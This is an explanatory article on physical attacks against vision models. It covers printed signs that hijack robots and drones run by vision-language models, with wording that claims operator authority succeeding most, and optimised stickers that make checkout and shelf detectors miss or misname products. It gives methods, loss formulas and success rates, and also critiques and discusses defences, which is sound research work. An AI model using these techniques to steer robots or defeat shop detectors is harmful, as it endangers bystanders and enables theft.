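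Landeg and Tambe tested a gentler response, in which the arm retraces its recent movements and the model tries again. On LIBERO-Long, this reduced failures by 19% to 48% in three VLA models that were not under attack. Retracing doesn't put displaced objects back, but the attacked arm in the LIBERO-Goal tests had barely touched anything, so this response might undo much of the harm there. If the patch were still in view, though, the model would probably repeat its errors.

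## Can written signs redirect a robot that understands language?

A robot that understands language may be open to attack by a sign in ordinary words, as well as by optimised patches, which mean nothing to people and take a program to design. In a 2025 experiment with a small robotic vehicle, printed signs led GPT-4o to order the vehicle towards an obstacle in about nine out of ten cases. A sign can be a misleading label, which gives false evidence about what something is, or a command, which tells the robot what to do.

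### Why words in a picture affect a model

Many vision models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, CLIP chooses the class c with the highest value of

cos( f(image), g("a photo of a c") )

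where f and g are the two encoders. A word written in the scene can move the image's embedding towards the embedding of that word, so the word competes with the object's appearance.

Commands matter for vision-language models, which take pictures and text and write an answer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

As in OpenVLA, a language model f_l receives the image I through one encoder, f_v, and the prompt p through another, f_t, but here the output y is text. The owner's instruction enters through f_t and the words on a sign through f_v, but nothing in this design gives the instruction priority, so the model has to learn to prioritize it during training. It can't just learn to ignore writing in images, because the writing on packaging and road signs is usually good evidence.

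### Misleading labels

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put a piece of paper reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This experiment, from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, is the best-known example of a misleading label.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness with 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The team then repeated the test with the writing covered. Across 99 models of CLIP's type, the writing reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows results for one of these models and several vision-language models.

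| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large version from OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so this version of CLIP usually chose the word over the object. Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP image encoder, which suggests that a larger language model can partly make up for an encoder's weakness. A larger model did not always help, though, as a 13B version of LLaVA did no better than the 7B one.

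The meaning of the words matters much more than their appearance. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) edited the misleading text in 600 pictures and tested two small vision-language models on them. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the original text and 64.6% when they blurred, rotated or otherwise restyled it. When they removed the text or changed its meaning, accuracy rose to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures. In a second test, text irrelevant to the question had little influence, even when it fitted the picture.

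Newer models still make such errors on some tasks. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 on whether pictures were real or AI-made, and found that false labels and written instructions both caused more errors than random text. Judging whether a picture is real may be unusually easy to disrupt, since the visual evidence is often subtle.

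None of these experiments tested a checkout, so their results are only suggestive for product recognition. Westerhoff and colleagues photographed everyday objects, some of them in shops, but their test involved a choice between two names, while a checkout must choose among many products. Most packages also carry writing, so a false label would have to compete with a true one.

### A false label in a robot's map

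Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested how a label affects a simulated household robot that fetches objects. They placed a sticker with the requested object's name on the robot's expected route, nearer than the object itself. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs.

The robot used CLIP to compare each object it detected with the request, and accepted a match if the similarity was at least about 0.28. The requested object scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the requested object's name scored about as high as the object itself, so raising the threshold to exclude the sticker would also have excluded the object. The robot then stored the match in a three-dimensional map and did not check it again. In several runs it explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back for the sticker.

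In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself, a useless result. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of the sticker, which shows how a label could lead to a dangerous delivery. Iranmanesh and Liu report that the robot's original detector was not vulnerable. They added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. The robot also performed poorly without an attack, getting far enough for a fair test in only 59 of the 1,199 tasks they examined.

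### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", targets robots whose vision-language model makes decisions in words, such as "stop" or "turn left". Burbano and colleagues look for the sign π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ]

Here f is the whole model, p is the robot's prompt, Iᵢ is one of several photographs of the scene, and yᵢ is the decision the attacker wants. The function g pastes the sign into the photograph with a mask, as in a patch attack. The sum counts the photographs for which the model gives that decision. As with a patch, optimising the sign over many views helps it work from new ones.

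In the first stage, a language model searches for the wording. It receives a description of the task, the robot's prompt and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short phrase. A program pastes the phrase into the photographs in high-contrast colours, queries the target and returns the score. The language model then proposes another phrase. The team stopped at ten phrases to limit the cost.

The second stage chooses a phrase and its colours together. The program divides the possible signs into regions and gives each region j a probability αⱼ. It samples some signs, keeps those with the best scores and updates

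αⱼ = Σᵢ 1(πᵢ is in region j) · γᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢ

where the sums cover the signs it kept, and γᵢ is a weight that corrects for how likely the program was to draw each sign. Over many rounds, it samples more and more from the regions that work. This requires only queries, not gradients.

A sign's wording contributes more to the attack's success than its appearance. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded in 6.3% of cases. Signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 25.5%, and the full method, which combines both, succeeded in 72.8%. It is unclear why colour matters so much. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the work, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that the team is still trying to understand such effects.

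### Drones, driving and a real vehicle

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. A drone had to choose an empty rooftop over a crowded one for an emergency landing. A driving system, DriveLM, had to choose a safe action in street scenes, such as braking for pedestrians. A tracking system, CloudTrack, had to find a particular police car, while the attacker put writing on a civilian car. This writing is a misleading label, since it changes what the car appears to be.

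The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer on images that the team had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the signs affected it less than the raw success rates suggest. (The paper's introduction claims up to 95.5% for tracking, but its tables go no higher than 92.5%.) In a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed continuously, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign and chose the unsafe one in 92% of runs when there was.

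For the physical test, the team parked a second robot in front of a small robotic vehicle, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to go forward 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign to one side. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with it to one side. These figures count decisions on photographs taken under varied lighting, not collisions. The baseline had no sign at all, rather than a harmless one, but badly worded signs had weak effects in simulation, so it is unlikely that just any piece of paper would have worked as well.

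In one case GPT-4o detected the danger but gave more weight to the sign. Its explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a crash, then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead.

### What later trials add

CHAI's attacker can query the target model and knows the robot's prompt. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed both advantages in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They chose their wording in advance, without knowing what the user would ask, and placed it where a model's attention was likely to fall. They also found that models were more likely to follow text that matched their assigned identity, such as a name, so the attacker may still need to know the robot's name.

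On a real ground vehicle, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time against six models, but only while the text was legible. Against GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% at 1 m to 70% at 4 m and 36% at 5 m. It was 30% when rough ground blurred the picture and 12% when the camera viewed the text at 60 degrees, although the paper calls the attack highly robust to viewing angle. Darkness made little difference. Distance may protect a robot only briefly, because a robot driving towards a sign will soon see it more clearly.

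Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, searched for positions where writing on a whiteboard or similar object would mislead a model. The writing led two models to misdescribe the scene in 52% and 56% of images from real homes, offices and streets. Such errors could mislead a robot that relies on the descriptions, but no robot acted on them in the experiment.

The clearest evidence on wording comes from *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026). They put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the scene and asked three models for a plan. The arm did not carry out the plans. Across 20 notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL. A friendly note with no instruction never produced the attacker's result, so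 writing alone was not enough.

Notes that resembled ordinary workplace labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the robot's instructions. More detailed instructions did not protect the robot. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule failed when the operator had only named a basket, but succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator had spelled out a rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

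In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. But the answer format put the choice of basket before the explanation, so the explanation may justify the choice without showing what caused it.

They also say Qwen resisted the notes because it overlooked them, and warn that a more prominent note might succeed. But their figures suggest a different reason, because Qwen usually rejected the notes it mentioned in its explanations. It explicitly rejected the note in about 345 trials and followed it in about 90, while GPT-4o rejected it in about 147 and followed it in about 486.

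### Signs compared with optimised patches

Signs seem to give an attacker more control than patches do. Patches on VLA models reliably made robots fail, but there was little evidence that they could make a robot carry out a task the attacker chose. A sign can often produce the decision the attacker wants, partly because the robot selects from a short list of commands. But none of these sign trials involved a VLA model, which outputs movements directly, so they don't show that a sign could steer a robot controlled by one.

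Burbano and colleagues also tried an optimised patch on the landing task. Even though they had full access to the model, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They used a different model, LLaVA, for this test, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the signs.

A sign also requires less technical knowledge. The attacker can write one by hand, though the wording matters, since plain labels and badly worded signs failed. Some wording transfers well between models. In simulation, Ling and colleagues' attack usually succeeded against nine of ten models and was consistently weak only against Claude 3.5 Haiku. But one of Samarakoon's notes always worked on Gemini under two of the three instructions and never worked on GPT-4o. All these command trials used models older than the leading ones of late 2026,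 so their success rates may not apply to current robots.

The main disadvantage for the attacker is that people can read the sign too. Writing it in a foreign language might hide its meaning from bystanders, and Burbano and colleagues misled the driving system with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Ling and colleagues found that switching from English to Chinese, French or Spanish reduced the success rate only slightly against GPT-4o, from 95% to 87% or 88%, but sharply against GPT-4 Turbo, from 98% to between 19% and 24%.

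A robot that ignored all writing would avoid such commands, but it would also miss a road worker's sign or a warning on a door. Burbano and colleagues note that checking who wrote an instruction is practical in a household, where the robot can identify everyone entitled to give orders, but not on a public street. They argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given its task and surroundings. GPT-4o chose to drive towards an obstacle it had just described, which shows that a model can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it.

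## How can one sticker confuse a checkout model about many products?

In 2020, Liu and colleagues misled Taobao and JD with a universal patch, designed to work on every product a checkout model knows. In digital tests with 200 products, it reduced the model's accuracy to 5.42% while covering about 0.4% of the image. It was much weaker against some other models, and the Taobao and JD test says less about tills than the headline figures suggest. (Aishan Liu, the first author, also led the 2020 work on altered furniture.)

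### Counting products from a picture

*RPC* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2019) defines automatic checkout as a counting task. A customer puts the goods on a counter, a camera photographs them, and the model predicts how many of each product are in the picture, with zero for products that aren't there. Those counts make up the shopping list.

A shop can't photograph every combination of products to train a checkout model, and its stock keeps changing, so it is easier to photograph each product on its own. Wei and colleagues built their dataset, RPC, around this constraint. It contains 83,739 images of 200 products, such as drinks, instant noodles, sweets and stationery. Of these, 53,739 show a single product on a turntable, which four cameras photographed at every 9 degrees of rotation. The other 30,000 are checkout images, taken from overhead, of 3 to 20 items placed at random on a white board.

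The main measure, checkout accuracy, counts a picture as correct only if the whole list is right:

cAcc = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ Σₖ |Pᵢₖ − Tᵢₖ| = 0 ]

Here Pᵢₖ is the predicted number of product k in image i, Tᵢₖ is the true number, and N is the number of images. A detector trained only on the single-product photographs got the whole list right in 0.01% of checkout images. The best of the 2019 baselines was trained on artificial checkout scenes, made by pasting cut-out products together and adding realistic light and shadow to half of the scenes. It got the whole list right in only 56.68% of images, even though it averaged fewer than one counting error per image. Each image contains about 12 items, so even a low error rate per item makes many lists wrong.

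Liu's team used RPC's images for a simpler task. The network they attacked, ResNet-152, assigned a product label to an image, and they measured how often the label was correct. Their digital results therefore show how often a patch makes a model misname a product, but not whether it would also hide the product from a detector. Na and colleagues later tested that for unmanned stores.

### Stage one: a pattern from hard examples

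An optimiser improves a patch in small steps, so it can get stuck at a pattern that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. The result therefore depends on the starting pattern. Liu and colleagues built theirs from hard examples, which are photographs that the model gets wrong. They chose the 200 training images that it misclassified with the lowest confidence. Such images lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to switch the model's label.

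The team wanted to combine the surface patterns of these photographs without copying the objects in them. Averaging the pixels would only produce a blur. They turned instead to a method from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. It describes an image x by its Gram matrix, whose entries are

Gᵢⱼ(x) = Σₖ Fᵢₖ(x) · Fⱼₖ(x)

where Fᵢₖ(x) is how strongly filter i in one layer of the network responds at position k. Suppose one filter responds to red and another to stripes. If both respond with 1 at the top left and 0 everywhere else, their entry in the matrix is 1. It is still 1 if the red stripes move to the bottom right, but it is 0 if the red and the stripes are in different places. The matrix thus records which features occur together and discards where they occur.

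The style loss compares the Gram matrix of the new, fused image x* with those of the hard examples xₖ:

L_s = average over k of ‖G(x*) − G(xₖ)‖²

A second term makes the model uncertain about the fused image. If yᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to product i, the term is the negative of the entropy:

L_u = Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

With 200 products, L_u is 0 when the model is certain and falls to about −5.3 when it gives every product the same probability. The paper writes this term as an average of log yᵢ, which works as intended only if the average is weighted by the probabilities. Minimising L_u is meant to produce a pattern near the boundaries of many products, so that it can push images of any of them across. The program minimises L_s + λ · L_u, and a λ of about 1 worked best.

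The fused image is larger than the patch, so the team kept only the parts that most influence the model's prediction y. They scored each position (i, j) with

aᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂y / ∂Zᵏᵢⱼ) · Zᵏᵢⱼ

where Zᵏᵢⱼ is the response of feature map k at that position. A position scores highly if the network responds strongly there and the prediction depends on that response. The highest-scoring pixels become the starting pattern.

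### Stage two: training on synthetic products

A universal patch normally needs many training photographs, because it has to work on objects that look very different. Liu and colleagues replaced the photographs with prototypes, synthetic images that contain the features the model associates most strongly with each product. To make a prototype of product t, a program adjusts an image x to minimise

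(1/C) Σ max(0, 10 − S_t(x) + S_c(x)), summed over every product c other than t

where C is the number of products and S_c(x) is the model's raw score for product c. If product t scores 12 and another product scores 5, the lead is 7 and the term for that product is 3. The term reaches zero once the lead is at least 10. (The published formula says "argmax", but maximising this quantity would produce an image that looks as little like product t to the model as possible.)

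The program then pastes the patch onto the prototypes and adjusts it to minimise

L_t = E[ P(t | I′) − max P(c | I′) ], with the maximum over every product c other than t

where I′ is a prototype of product t with the patch on it, and P is the probability the model assigns. If the correct product has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the difference is 0.3. It becomes negative when any other product overtakes the correct one, so the attack is untargeted, and a thief couldn't use it to choose a cheaper product.

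The average also covers random rotations of up to 30 degrees, distortions and affine transformations, which stretch or skew the patch. The team used this technique, called expectation over transformation, because checkouts scan goods from different angles and in different light. But all three transformations change only the patch's geometry, so they don't simulate changes in light. The loss also has no term to keep the colours printable, unlike the one Sharif and colleagues used to design their spectacle frames.

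### Results on the model behind the patch

Liu's team compared their patch with patches from three earlier methods: AdvPatch, which Brown and colleagues used for the toaster patch; RP2, which Eykholt and colleagues used for stop signs; and PSGAN, which uses a neural network to generate scrawl-like patches. They trained each earlier method on 10,000 product photographs and their own on 3,000 prototypes, 15 for each product. ResNet-152 labelled 5.42% of images correctly with the new patch and between 19.78% and 38.89% with the others.

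The lead is large, but the rivals' results kept fluctuating sharply during training, so the exact size of the lead depends partly on when training stopped. RP2 was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to alter particular road signs rather than 200 kinds of groceries.

The patch also worked on products it was not trained on. When the team trained it on 100 of the 200 products, the model's accuracy on the other 100 was 7.23%, compared with 31.62% for the best rival attack and 60.87% for the worst. The model itself had learned all 200 products. An attacker with access to the model would therefore not need to train the patch on every product the model recognizes.

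Most of the advantage came from the starting pattern. When the same training started from a white square, the model's accuracy under attack was 17.67%, only about 2 percentage points lower than under the best rival attack. Accuracy was 18.96% when training started from random noise and 16.11% when it started from a single hard example. Starting from textures fused from easy examples gave 24.09%, a weaker attack than starting from the white square, so product-like textures alone don't explain the benefit.

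To find out why, the team measured how many small steps it took to change the model's prediction for each starting pattern. The fused pattern needed the fewest steps towards every product, and the team offers this as the explanation for its strength. That is plausible, but the uncertainty term is designed to move the pattern towards the boundaries, so the measurement only confirms that this step worked. It does not show that being closer to the boundaries made the finished patch stronger.

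Using prototypes mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. A patch trained on 1,000 prototypes lowered accuracy to 6.51%, about the same as one trained on 2,000 photographs (6.57%) and clearly lower than one trained on 1,000 photographs (12.43%). Making the prototypes and training the patch took 5.1 hours, compared with 6.6 hours for training on 2,000 photographs. With 10,000 photographs, accuracy fell to 5.40%, almost the same as with 3,000 prototypes.

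The attacker still needs photographs for stage one, which searches the model's training images for hard examples. An attacker without access to the shop's model would also have to find or train a surrogate, and training one requires even more photographs.

### Why did the patch transfer to some models and not others?

Liu and colleagues made their patches using ResNet-152, then tested them on three other networks. The table shows how often each network still identified the product correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

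| Patch | ResNet-101 | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 56.19% | 51.11% | 73.82% |
| RP2 | 73.52% | 68.27% | 81.25% |
| PSGAN | 51.26% | 49.39% | 74.69% |
| Liu and colleagues | 22.24% | 31.68% | 73.72% |

The new patch was far stronger than its rivals against ResNet-101, a shallower version of the surrogate. Against VGG-16 it had no real advantage. AdvPatch was within 0.1 percentage points of it, and did slightly better when an answer counted as correct if the right product was among the model's top three or top five. The comparison also omits each network's accuracy without a patch. AlexNet is an old and fairly weak network, so some of its errors may have nothing to do with the sticker.

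Such uneven transfer is common. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made faint changes to whole images using a related surrogate, ResNet-50. A basic iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and VGG-16 on 36.5%. It fooled a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, on 7.5%. A more elaborate attack called GRA raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the vision transformer. Transfer therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as on how similar the models are.

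Patches made on one model can also fool another. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made on convolutional detectors, the older type of network, also fooled transformer classifiers. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), patches against the robot model OpenVLA worked best when the surrogate, the model used to make them, was OpenVLA's direct ancestor. When the surrogate shared neither OpenVLA's language model nor its image encoder, the patches did little more than random ones.

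Prototypes may make transfer harder because they show what one particular network responds to. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) observe that universal attacks trained on such synthetic images often transfer poorly because the images fit the surrogate too closely. Their own attack, which changes the whole image, trains instead on random crops of the perturbation as it develops. The checkout patch gave nearly identical results with prototypes and photographs, but those results appear to come from ResNet-152 itself, so they don't settle whether photographs would have produced a patch that transferred better to VGG-16.

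The team's next version focused on this weakness. In *Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept the textures from hard examples. But they replaced the idea behind the prototypes, that a model has preferred features for each class, with what they call attentional bias, the tendency of different models to attend to similar parts of the same image. A patch that disrupts this shared pattern should work on models the attacker has never seen. They tested the patch on RPC, Taobao and JD again and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

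The premise that different models share attention patterns fits the team's work on embodied agents, where an agent with a different image network depended on many of the same views as the surrogate. But attention can help an attack transfer only to the extent that the models share it, and a shop's model may have learned from different products, cameras and backgrounds.

### Does the attack depend on texture?

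Liu and colleagues justify stage one with the claim that neural networks rely more on texture than on shape. The claim comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with elephant skin. Convolutional networks tended to name the texture, and people the shape.

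Later experiments have weakened this claim. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two kinds in conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the outlines of an object's parts. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape.

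In the checkout paper, Liu and colleagues cite networks' good performance on shuffled images as further evidence of texture bias. In Burgert's test, performance stayed good only while the pieces were large enough to contain recognisable parts. However, the smoothing filter removed only about half of the measurable texture, so the network may depend on texture somewhat more than the 80% figure implies.

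Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original pictures were hard even for people to recognise, and that the supposed textures also carried information about shape. ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.77 on the original pictures but 0.49 on a new, clearer set, where 0.5 means no bias.

The 2018 pictures and the checkout patch both use Gram matrices to capture texture. If these matrices also capture fragments of outlines, stage one probably copies local shapes along with textures, and the patch could work even though the theory behind it is partly wrong. A checkout model may also have to rely on surface patterns more than a model that tells cats from cars, because many products in RPC have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in what is printed on the packet. Burgert and colleagues found that reliance on texture varies with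 the subject and was strongest for aerial and satellite images.

Liu and colleagues also built the starting pattern with each part of the stage-one loss alone, which allows a more direct check. The table shows the accuracy after the full attack.

| Loss in stage one | ResNet-152 (surrogate) | ResNet-101 | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 15.73% | 72.55% | 72.65% | 77.05% |
| Uncertainty only | 5.47% | 61.82% | 49.42% | 75.21% |
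| Both | 5.42% | 22.24% | 31.68% | 73.72% |

Against the surrogate model, all of the attack's measurable effect came from the uncertainty term, and matching textures added nothing. Texture did matter when the attack was transferred to other models. Adding the style loss to the uncertainty term cut ResNet-101's accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. This may be because similar networks respond to similar surface patterns, while the uncertainty term alone exploits quirks specific to the surrogate.

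Small differences between these results are weak evidence. With λ raised to 10, so that uncertainty dominated, accuracy was 12.01%. Dropping the style loss altogether, the extreme case of a large λ, gave 5.47%. There is no obvious reason why a mostly uncertain pattern should attack less effectively than both a balanced one and a wholly uncertain one, so results may vary by several points between runs. The 40-point gain on ResNet-101 is too large to dismiss as variation of this kind.

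### Four products on Taobao and JD

For the physical test, the team took 80 photographs of four products, at five angles from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right and four distances from 0.3 to 1 m. The team then stuck printed patches on the products and repeated the photographs for each method.

| Sticker | Correct on Taobao | Correct on JD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.00% |
| AdvPatch | 66.25% | 72.50% |
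| RP2 | 61.25% | 68.75% |
| PSGAN | 66.25% | 63.75% |
| Liu and colleagues | 56.25% | 55.00% |

The drop on Taobao from 80 correct answers to 45 is too large to be chance variation between photographs, but it is less clear that the computed pattern caused it. The paper reports no test on either platform with a plain or randomly patterned sticker, although the digital tests included a white patch. Any sticker can cover part of a brand name or make a carton look like something else, and ordinary patches caused many failures in some of the robot experiments.

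All four rival stickers reduced accuracy on Taobao by 34 to 44 percentage points, a narrow range given how differently the methods had performed in the digital tests. RP2 had been the weakest method against the other three networks, but it was the strongest of the rivals on Taobao. These results would make sense if much of the effect came from simply having a conspicuous sticker on the product, but they don't prove it, because the rival stickers were all optimised patches too.

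Liu's sticker caused the most errors on both platforms, but by small margins. Taobao misidentified the product in 35 of the 80 photographs with Liu's sticker and 31 with RP2, while JD misidentified it in 36 with Liu's sticker and 29 with PSGAN. Differences of four and seven photographs could easily be chance, particularly as the photographs show only four products. Each product appeared in 20 photographs, so the 35 errors on Taobao could have come almost entirely from two products.

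The sticker's share of the image also varied with its distance from the camera. In a pinhole camera model, a sticker covers about 11 times as much of the image at 0.3 m as at 1 m, so the 0.4% coverage in the digital tests doesn't apply to the physical tests.

Liu and colleagues also put stickers on four products from outside RPC's 200 categories. Taobao recognised these products in 42 of 64 photographs (65.63%). The team takes this as evidence that the patch works on products its surrogate was not trained on, but gives no accuracy for the same products without a sticker, so the size of the effect is unknown.

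Taobao and JD also have a different task from a till. They have to match a customer's photograph, taken anywhere, to a huge and varied catalogue, so a carton of milk can be misidentified as a decoration. A till only has to distinguish among the goods its shop sells, usually with a fixed camera and controlled lighting. The shorter list rules out absurd answers and might make recognition more robust, but it also contains close look-alikes, such as two flavours of the same drink, and a small change could be enough to make the till confuse them.

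## How well do patches work on shelf cameras and in shopping carts?

Printed patches can fool a detector in a shop-like setup, at least when the attacker has full access to it. In a 2025 test with a webcam at a shelf, patches hid snacks from the detector in 69.1% of video frames but made it mistake one snack for another in only 10.1%. In a 2023 test with a shopping cart, patches made a detector mistake expensive products for cheap ones in 80% of videos. Success was much lower when the attacker had made the patch with a different kind of model from the one being attacked.

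### A shelf with one webcam

Na and colleagues mounted a webcam at a shelf to imitate an unstaffed store. They argue that using an ordinary colour camera is realistic because companies are giving up depth cameras and weight sensors to save money. The shelf held real snack packets and lifelike models of fruit.

The team trained two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to recognise 21 snacks, and trained both again on 10 kinds of fruit. Each training set had about 1,600 photographs, plus altered copies. On test photographs without a patch, the detectors had a mean average precision (a standard score for finding and naming objects) of at least 0.994 out of 1. But the 21 snacks had distinct colours and shapes, which makes the task easier than in a shop that sells products that look alike.

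The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector. The optimiser varied the patch's brightness, contrast and angle and added noise. The patch sat on the product in hiding and altering attacks, but could also sit on the background in creating attacks.

The hiding attack lowers the objectness score and the highest class score together, which worked better in every test than lowering either alone. Of the two single-score attacks, lowering objectness worked better against YOLO v5 and lowering class scores worked better against Faster R-CNN. Na and colleagues explain that YOLO uses objectness early to decide whether an object is present. Faster R-CNN's region proposals are harder to suppress, so the later step that classifies each region is the easier target.

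### Does it help to match the packet's colours?

A thief may have no access to a shop's model but can easily find out what its products look like. Na and colleagues noticed that patches designed to imitate a product tended to take on its colours, so they added a loss term that rewards this:

L_His = Σᵢ (H_ref(i) − H_p(i))² / (H_ref(i) + H_p(i))

H_ref and H_p are histograms of the product's photograph and the patch. Each records the share of pixels in each of 256 ranges of colour values. If a range contains 30% of the product's pixels and 10% of the patch's, it adds 0.1 to the loss. The histograms don't record where the colours are, so a patch could have the same histogram as the product and look nothing like it.

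The new term helped only slightly. In digital tests, it raised the success rate of altering attacks on snacks from 16.5% to at most 18.0%, and that of creating attacks on fruit from 44.0% to at most 48.0%.

The evidence behind the idea was also mixed. Na and colleagues had compared colour similarity with attack success for 63 patches, using five similarity measures in two colour spaces, then repeated the comparison for only the more successful patches. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, patches closer to the product's colours tended to be less successful. The team chose the measure with the strongest positive correlation, 0.401.

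Knowing the product's colours saved computation but did not produce stronger patches. Patches that started from the product's average colour reached their final strength after about 86 passes through the training data, compared with 127 for those that started from random noise and 140 for those that started from plain grey.

### Results on the shelf

The physical tests used only YOLO v5. For each type of attack, the team put five randomly chosen products on the shelf and kept a patch in view for 150 consecutive frames. They tried five target products for the creating and altering attacks. The table compares the average success of the printed patches with the best digital result against the same detector.

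| Attack | Snacks, digital | Snacks, printed | Fruit, digital | Fruit, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 91.1% | 69.1% | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| Creating | 34.7% | 24.0% | 47.9% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 18.0% | 10.1% | 23.4% | 10.2% |

The printed patches did worse in every case, but the shelf tests covered only some of the products, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much worse patches do in physical tests.

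The number of frames also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At the webcam's top speed, 150 frames last five seconds, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The hiding rates therefore depend mostly on how well the patches happened to work on five snacks and five fruits. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues more broadly that success rates over video frames don't allow a fair comparison of patches. Na and colleagues varied the light, the viewing angle and the size of the print, and show examples of patches that still worked when they were tilted or smaller than the product. However, they don't give a success rate for each condition.

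They also tested printed patches of random noise, a control that the Taobao and JD test lacked. YOLO v5 still identified the product correctly in all but four of the 150 frames for one snack, and all but two for one fruit, so covering part of these two products was not enough to hide them.

Two products are a small sample, however, and noise did more damage in the digital tests, where it made YOLO v5 miss 33.6% of snacks and 39.4% of fruit. (The digital tests count a product as hidden whenever the detector no longer identifies it correctly, so these figures may include some products that were detected but misnamed.) Noise hid far more from Faster R-CNN, 65.7% of snacks and 70.4% of fruit, while the best adversarial patches hid 81.5% and 92.2%. A thief facing that detector could therefore get most of an adversarial patch's hiding effect from any busy sticker. But in creating and altering attacks,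 noise almost never produced the name the attacker wanted.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, repeated the hiding attack on the same 21 snacks. They connected a webcam to a small Nvidia computer, moved patches across the products and counted how many of the last 100 frames contained no detection. They describe a detector without special training as generally vulnerable, and it missed the product in four of the five cases they illustrate. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication.

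### Why is a false name harder to produce than no name?

An altering attack succeeds only if the detector stops reporting the true product and reports the attacker's chosen product instead. On the shelf, the detector often stopped recognising the true product without reporting the chosen one, so many failed altering attacks worked as partial hiding attacks. That might serve a thief just as well, unless the store checks goods it can't identify.

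The chosen product's score is also hard to raise because it starts near zero. Against Faster R-CNN, altering did no better than random noise on fruit, with a success rate of 2.1% compared with 2.4% for noise.

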